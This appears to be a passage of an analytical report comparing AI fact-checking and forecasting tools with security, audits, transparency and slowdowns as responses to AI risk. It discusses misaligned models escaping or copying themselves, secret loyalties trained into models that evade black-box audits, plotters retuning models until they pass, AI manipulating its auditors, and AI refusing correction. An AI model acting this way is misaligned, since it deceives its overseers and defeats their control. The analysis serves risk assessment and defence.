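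Later models do much better. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 705 Americans and chatbots that used GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. Trust changed by these average amounts in the two experiments:

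| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot was right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Chatbot was wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |

He and colleagues made one chatbot lean left and the other right, but the slant mattered surprisingly little. The bottom row is less encouraging, because when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people lost about as much trust in the headline as they gained when the chatbot was right.

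If people are equally likely to believe a tool whether it is right or wrong, it helps them only if it is right more often than they are. Imagine officials who face 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 30 of them wrong. Their tool is right 85% of the time, and they follow it in 40% of the cases where it disagrees with them. It corrects about 10 mistakes (30 × 0.85 × 0.4) and introduces about 4 new ones (70 × 0.15 × 0.4). Officials who would get only 10 decisions wrong would correct about 3 mistakes with the same tool and make about 5 new ones. Accurate confidence estimates from the tool could prevent much of this harm, provided that the officials paid attention to them.

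He and colleagues required everyone to consult a chatbot and measured trust immediately afterwards, whereas *@Grok Is This True?* looks at what people do when nobody is paying them. Between February and September 2025, users of X sent 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to two AI chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, each chatbot agreed with human fact-checkers a little over half the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, so some of these posts were hard for anyone to judge.

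In the same study's experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. When people knew the source of the fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. The chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments had no famous brand, which may be why their politics mattered so little.

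### Conversations, assistants and notes

AI can also change firmly held beliefs. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used an AI model to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others found language models just as effective at increasing such beliefs, so the effect depends largely on what the operator wants. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes models that had safeguards for retrieving accurate information and tailored their messages to each person. In an experiment with 1,265 participants around the 2024 American presidential election, these models moved people's beliefs towards the truth.

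*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The experiment couldn't show why. The assistant may have supplied useful facts, or it may just have made people think for longer, in which case a list of questions to consider might have worked nearly as well.

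*Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice before they decide. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. An official would guess 20% on her own and the AI estimates 40%, so the average is exactly right. If she sees the AI's estimate first and raises her own to 35%, the average becomes 37.5%. The briefing assistant could ask her to write down her estimate before showing her its own.

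Community Notes offers a test outside the laboratory. Volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, especially on the right. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which probably explains part of the gap.

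Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, found that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, and that 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI-written ones. The researchers work for SpaceXAI and built that writer, but they have published its code.

Neither paper tests whether the AI notes changed what readers believed. He and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that people used Community Notes less after Grok and Perplexity became available on X, so one tool may also reduce the use of another.

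### Persuasion that doesn't need to be accurate

Someone who wants to spread a false belief can use AI too. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

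Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but their results didn't significantly improve. They matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which reduced its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across the 13 kinds of persuader in the comparison, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

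People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. Forethought calls this problem epistemic misalignment, and here it occurred in ordinary conversations about public policy.

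Some models in the study were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate, so these results don't prove that a model has to become less accurate to become more persuasive. But inaccuracy hardly reduced how much listeners were persuaded, so a developer who trained a model only to persuade would have little reason to keep it accurate. A developer who cared about accuracy could build a model that was both persuasive and truthful, but its users would have trouble telling it from a persuasive model that was inaccurate.

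Persuasive AI could help supporters of reasoning tools convince people. A truthful assistant that could present 37 relevant facts might persuade a minister whom a human adviser couldn't. But whoever has the most persuasive system gains an advantage, whether or not they are right. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could be a rich organisation that uses AI, or a developer that decides which positions its models will argue for. They add that misaligned AI systems could try to influence the people who audit them.

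When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single misleading conversation, but it also suggests that informing officials about AI risk once, long before they have to decide anything, might do little good. A tool they consult on the day of the decision doesn't depend on the effect lasting for months.

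### From beliefs to decisions

Better information changes some small decisions. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a Community Note, and another in which notes reduced the spread of such posts by 62% on average. The second study also found that a note raised the odds that users would delete their own misleading posts by 103%. If 10% of them would have deleted their posts anyway, a note would raise that to about 18%. This is encouraging, because admitting a mistake in public is harder than quietly changing an opinion. But deleting a post is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

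Getting people to give away money is a slightly harder test. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. When participants faced a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. The experiment shows that AI can change what people do, but it tested whether AI could persuade them, not whether it could help them correct a mistake.

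Most of the evidence about decisions inside governments and companies shows only that some of them buy forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest customers, because they can act as soon as they think a forecast will make them money. The forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation might develop. The article doesn't describe any decision the British government changed as a result.

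*Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that the main challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them. Its author would like AI forecasting to succeed, so this admission carries more weight. A hedge fund can act on a forecast more easily than a minister can, because it has one aim and can trade within seconds. A minister has several aims, needs her colleagues to agree, and may suffer more for an unpopular decision than for a wrong one.

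Researchers could test the effect on officials by giving a tool to a random half of them. Suppose 30% of officials make the safer choice without the tool and 40% make it with the tool. A trial would need about 700 officials to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Perhaps only a few hundred people make most of the important decisions about misaligned AI, so the trial would have to use other officials and easier decisions, such as how to spend a city's road budget. Its results might not carry over to a company director who has billions of dollars at stake and a rival close behind.

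### Whether people would come to agree about AI risk

Some decisions, such as a treaty or a law, need agreement between people who now disagree strongly about the danger. None of the experiments described here gave reasoning tools to both people who are worried about AI and people who aren't, and measured whether their estimates converged. The evidence from politics is mixed. AI fact-checks moved people on the left and right in the same direction, which should narrow their disagreements. But when He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who disagree about AI risk might also choose tools they expect to support their views.

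A good tool could at least explain each side to the other, but current AI forecasters seem poor at this. Astral Codex Ten asked the Institute's experts what happens if someone tells an AI to adopt the view that AI will advance very quickly. They replied that the AI gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without really working out what the view implies. A sceptic wouldn't learn much from that about why others are worried.

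Forecasting contests could help if the two sides found questions that would be settled soon and on which they expected different answers. Progress would still be slow. Suppose a sceptic gives the worried side's account of AI only a 1% chance of being right, and each question concerns an event that is twice as likely under that account as under her own. If the first event happens, her 1% becomes about 2%. Seven independent questions would all have to turn out this way to bring her above 50%. If they were settled one after another, at six months each, that would take three and a half years. The two sides could ask many questions at once, but many of the answers would depend on the same thing, such as how fast AI improves, so they wouldn't count as independent evidence.

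The sceptic also has to accept that these events bear on whether AI is dangerous. She might agree that AI has advanced faster than she expected and still think people will control it easily. The remaining disagreement may also be about values, as in Douglas's example of people who would accept some danger in return for faster cures.

Persuasive AI could produce agreement much faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders. But the AI argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, so the agreement isn't evidence that the position was right. If a campaign used AI to persuade legislators of the correct view of AI risk, a rival campaign with a better model could change their minds again.

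### Reach and the share of mistakes corrected

The formula for the tools' effect includes their reach, u, and the share of mistakes within reach that they correct, q. There is no defensible range for reach. People sent Grok and Perplexity about 7,000 fact-checking requests a day, but nobody knows how many came from people making important decisions. A list of forecasting companies' customers doesn't show how many of those customers heed the forecasts, or what share of important decisions they make.

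The tools are probably cheap enough to be widely used. Forethought estimates that a good model could check a post and write a note if needed for between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It expects adoption and trust to be the bottlenecks. Astral Codex Ten finds it hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously and much easier to convince people who already work on AI safety. The tools might therefore reach AI safety grantmakers long before they reach cabinet ministers.

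The experiments help a little in estimating q. A tool can't correct a mistake unless it gives the right answer, its user believes it, and the user then decides differently. For news headlines, the chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time. If a tool was right 85% of the time, 40% of users changed their minds when it was right, and 30% of those users changed their decisions, q would be 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 10%. The earlier example used that value, so its assumption isn't absurd. But only the first of these three numbers comes from data, and accuracy may be much lower for a conditional question about an unprecedented AI system. The third number could be close to zero if rivals or colleagues kept users from acting on their new beliefs.

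A government that already buys AI forecasts could start to fill this gap cheaply. It could ask officials to record their estimate and preferred option before and after reading each forecast, and later check which choices turned out better. Within a year or two, it would have a rough value of q for ordinary decisions and a count of the good decisions that the tool had changed for the worse.

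## Whether alignment and policy work are as narrow as the claim assumes

An AI company that prevents the theft of its best model also keeps it from terrorists who might have bought a stolen copy. The same precautions could stop a misaligned model from copying itself to a computer outside the company, or an executive from secretly training a model to serve her.

The case for AI reasoning tools often relies on the assumption that targeted work, unlike the tools, pays off only if the risk it addresses proves large. This is true of some targeted work, such as screening DNA orders, which makes an engineered pandemic less likely but does almost nothing about the other three risks. But if most targeted work resembled the company's security, the tools would lose much of their advantage, because they would have to perform better to match work that also reduces other risks, even slightly.

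### Security against thieves, insiders and AI

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought expects strong security for the weights to limit the spread of powerful models, which would reduce misuse, and to make it harder for a rogue model to escape. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that security could also ease a race with China. If the United States knew that China couldn't steal its models, it could count on keeping more of its lead and would have less reason to rush.

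Some attackers would rather change a model than steal it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems among those who might tamper with one. Insiders and misaligned AI can both use their direct access to the systems and data a company uses for training, so a rule that two employees must approve every change to the training data would obstruct both.

Access controls protect only partly against misalignment. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that unintended goals can come from training itself, and access controls can't prevent that because it doesn't require a break-in. They could still stop a misaligned model from passing its goals to its successor. They would do little about gradual disempowerment, since the firms that replace their workers are paying customers entitled to use the model.

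### Audits for hidden goals

Alignment auditors look for goals that a model is hiding. These could be accidents of training or secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a company executive or a foreign state, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses roughly this definition. One audit could reveal either kind of goal, so it could make both an AI takeover and a coup less likely.

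Some experimental evidence supports this. In a test described by United Nations University, three of four auditing teams identified a model's hidden objective, even though the model had been trained not to admit to the behaviour. According to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the teams were helped by finding the training data that had implanted the objective, and an accidental goal is less likely to leave such a trace. Auditors also need good access to the model, because researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models that evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers.

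Secret loyalties are in one way easier to look for than unintended goals, which could be almost anything. A model could plausibly be loyal to only a limited number of people and organisations, so auditors can work through a list of names and check whether the model becomes more willing to do something harmful for any of them.

But a plotter who knows the tests can keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose an audit catches 60% of secretly loyal models. If the plotter privately ran it on ten versions, and the results were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one version got through. Auditors could keep some tests secret, but that would make the audit harder for outsiders to judge.

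Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if one company had a very large lead, its systems might be the only ones powerful enough to vet its own products for the military, and that nobody should trust them to do that impartially.

### Letting outsiders see

An employee might learn that managers have ignored signs of misalignment, that a model's safeguards against misuse don't work, or that the chief executive has a private version of the model. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes her more likely to report any of these. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, which firms can bring about without hiding anything.

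Whistleblower protection is useful only while companies have employees. In a short story published with *AI-enabled coups*, a project leader replaces his researchers, a few at a time, with AI systems that answer only to him. Hadshar worries that such systems may have no good way to blow the whistle.

Transparency rules could require a company to disclose what its models can do and what it is using large amounts of computing power for, so that the public wouldn't have to depend on a brave employee to reveal it. Regulators could then see that the company had begun to automate its own research, and legislators could see that a few executives had a much better model than everyone else. The effect on misuse is less clear, since defenders could use a report on a model's dangerous abilities to prepare, but thieves could use it to decide what to steal. Few people would want to rely on one company's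 good character, though someone who trusted a company to solve alignment might object that the rules would hold it back.

### Slowing down

A reader of the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration complained that it had left out the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people know how to make it safe. Supporters usually justify such a ban by the danger of misalignment, but it would also keep a small group from using superintelligence to overpower everyone else.

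Someone questioned in reply whether a group would need superintelligence to gain dangerous amounts of power. If less capable systems were enough, the ban would also have to cover AGI and perhaps, fairly soon, most AI development. The reader thought this made little difference in practice, because AGI could quickly produce superintelligence and any workable ban would have to stop both.

A slowdown short of a ban could also help with power concentration. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved very quickly, the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what happened to the rest of the world. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. With slower progress, other companies and governments would have more time to catch up or agree on rules. Forethought also argues that racing leaves less time and money for precautions, which makes AI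 takeover, the spread of dangerous technology and coups more likely. A slowdown that ended the race would help with all three.

It could also delay gradual disempowerment. Revenue from AI might make governments less responsive to their citizens, as oil money often does, but Hadshar pointed out to 80,000 Hours that oil-rich Norway has remained democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. If so, a delay would give other countries time to strengthen their institutions first. Hadshar also noted, though, that Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states. If Norway stayed democratic because of that lower share, a delay would only postpone the problem.

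*AI-enabled coups* gives a political reason to combine these arguments. Governments that see no strong evidence of misalignment might still agree to slow down because they fear a coup. A commenter raised the more cynical possibility that leaders who believed in the danger would put their own allies in charge of the AI companies and race harder against China.

A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, and may then face more pressure to race. A worldwide halt would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere, and whoever controlled the inspectors would gain power. The biggest difficulty is getting governments to agree. Still, a small increase in the chance of agreement could reduce risk as much as a modest tool. If a slowdown would cut every risk by 20%, a campaign that raised the chance of a slowdown by five percentage points would cut each risk by 1% on average,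 the same as the reasoning tools in the earlier example.

### One project or several

Some proposals would merge all Western development of AGI into one project, so that American companies no longer had to race each other. Forethought found the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses. It would also work closely with the government and have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Its designers could add checks and balances, but a government could repeal those more easily than it could recreate the lost competition.

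The benefits are also uncertain. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, so slowing the race at home could intensify it abroad. Competition can even improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals.

Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If each of five projects independently had a 10% chance of having its model stolen, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer unless its own risk was above 41%. But it might attract much more determined attacks and employ just as many people who could leak or spy. Governments could also help protect several projects.

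The critics make a similar point about misalignment, that every additional project is another chance for somebody to take a reckless gamble. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. One careful company could still help the rest by publishing either an alignment method that works or convincing evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous models. Forethought prefers measures that help whether there is one project or several.

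### Obedient AI and its masters

If alignment research succeeds in making AI do what its developers intend, it will reduce the risk of AI takeover. It may also help someone who plans to seize power using an AI that is secretly loyal to them. They too have to solve a version of the alignment problem, because the AI might otherwise end up with a different hidden goal and betray them.

Developers could instead train AI to refuse some orders. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that traits such as obedience and honesty will affect the chance of AI takeover and, even if researchers solve alignment, will affect power concentration and other catastrophes. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that companies need never create a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without ethical limits. Such models are useful in safety tests, but companies could remove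 the limits for one test at a time and delete the resulting model afterwards. The drawback of training AI to refuse orders is that an AI with firm but mistaken values might also refuse correction.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* favors obedient AI even if only a few people benefit. It argues that the owners of an obedient superintelligence without rivals would be so safe that they would start to behave better, and it puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%. It also argues that wide access would be unstable, because people could use their AI to develop better AI and new weapons. The argument depends on the owners being fairly ordinary people, and Hadshar suspects that those who seize power often aren't.

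A related argument is that preventing coups could be a mistake. Suppose the future is worth 100, and an AI takeover would destroy all of that value while a human takeover would destroy only 10. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, the expected loss is 30. A dictator who removed that chance would reduce the expected loss to 10. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* used this reasoning to argue that work against coups is a particularly weak choice.

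There are several good replies. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have people supervise it because most of them would oppose the plan. Suppose the loss is 100 if the AI keeps the power for itself and 10 if the coup succeeds. If there were a 25% chance of the first outcome and the coup otherwise succeeded, the expected loss would be 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5, slightly worse than having no coup. And if the AI did hand over power, alignment had probably already gone well. The chance of AI takeover without the coup might then have been only 5%, so the coup would have replaced an expected loss of 5 with a loss of 10.

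The score of 10 is also doubtful. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. If a human takeover were at least as bad as an AI takeover, replacing an AI takeover with a human one would gain nothing.

Finnveden adds that making secret loyalties harder to plant could reduce the risk of AI takeover, because plotters would be less willing to hand power to an AI that might betray them. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this may not help much, since many plotters might accept a 90% chance of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

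Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. *AI-enabled coups* warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. The secrecy that kept spies out would also hide what those executives or officials did with the systems. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends that AI projects share frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. A court or legislature could use a shared model on the company's servers without receiving a copy, so the company could still keep the weights secure.

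### The measures side by side

In the table, a dagger marks an entry with some evidence behind it. The others rest on argument alone.

| Measure | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights and training | Helps: models can't easily escape or alter their successors | Helps: fewer groups get dangerous models | Helps: insiders find it harder to tamper | Unclear: firms can still replace workers |
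| Alignment audits | Helps†: auditors have found a planted goal | Unclear: attackers can misuse a model that has no hidden goal | Helps†: audits may find secret loyalties, though some evade black-box tests | Unclear: honest AI can still replace people |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps: staff can report ignored warnings | Helps: staff can report weak safeguards | Helps: staff can report private models | Unclear: there may be nothing hidden to report |
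| Transparency rules | Helps: outsiders can spot reckless projects | Mixed: reports inform defenders and thieves | Helps: rivals and courts learn who has what | Unclear: people might see the trend but not stop it |
| Slowing or halting development | Helps: researchers get more time | Helps: dangerous models arrive later | Mixed: leads stay smaller, but enforcers gain power | Helps: institutions get more time |
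| One Western project | Mixed: less racing at home, perhaps more with China | Mixed: fewer targets, but stronger attacks | Harms: no Western rival can check it | Unclear: less access to AI could weaken people or keep them in work |
| More obedient AI | Helps: AI does what developers intend | Mixed: it keeps to safety rules, but thieves could retrain it to obey them | Harms: rulers need fewer willing people | Mixed: people keep formal control, but firms hand over work sooner |
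| Strict secrecy | Mixed: it prevents theft but hides unsafe work | Helps: attackers learn less | Harms: abuses stay hidden | Unclear: it could slow adoption or hide its effects |
| Reasoning tools | Helps: developers may stop underestimating the danger | Mixed†: attackers and defenders both plan better | Mixed†: the public and the plotters both learn more | Mixed: warnings come earlier, but people rely more on AI |

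Only four of the 36 entries have a dagger, and none of the evidence behind them measures a change in the risk. The audit experiments tested whether people could find a hidden goal, the laboratory trial tested whether general-purpose AI helped novices, and the studies of coups and backsliding mostly cover the period before capable AI.

No measure helps in all four columns, so none is robust in the strict sense. By this standard, the tools do no better than security or whistleblower protection. But counting the columns where each measure helps is a poor way to choose between measures, because one large benefit can outweigh three small ones.

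How much a harmful side effect matters also depends on which risk is largest. Suppose an alignment programme cuts misalignment risk by 5% but raises the risk of power concentration by 2% and of gradual disempowerment by 1%. If the four risks are equal, the programme cuts total risk by only 0.5%, so tools that cut it by 1% would be better. If misalignment made up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the programme would cut total risk by 3.2% and be much better than the tools.

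### What the tools still have to themselves

The contrast holds for DNA screening but not for much of AI security and policy. Supporters of reasoning tools could still point out that the tools may help with dangers nobody has foreseen and that people can build them without permission.

A slowdown shares the first advantage because it gives people more time to notice a new danger, whatever it is. Whistleblower protection can share it too, if the law covers any serious threat to the public rather than only listed ones. A forecasting system might identify the danger sooner than either, but as the example of the fifth world showed, nobody knows how well it would work on a problem with no precedent.

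The second advantage isn't unique to the tools either. Independent researchers can study alignment and develop audits without asking a government or an AI company, especially on models that anyone can download. Campaigners can argue for a law without permission, just as developers can build a forecaster without it, though both depend on other people to act on the result.

A reasoning tool can improve its users' decisions even if only a tenth of the intended users adopt it, whereas a bill that falls one vote short protects nobody. Hadshar's argument that the tools would make the results of a portfolio of political work steadier is therefore strongest for tools whose users can act alone, such as a safety manager with the authority to delay a release or a journalist who can publish what she finds.
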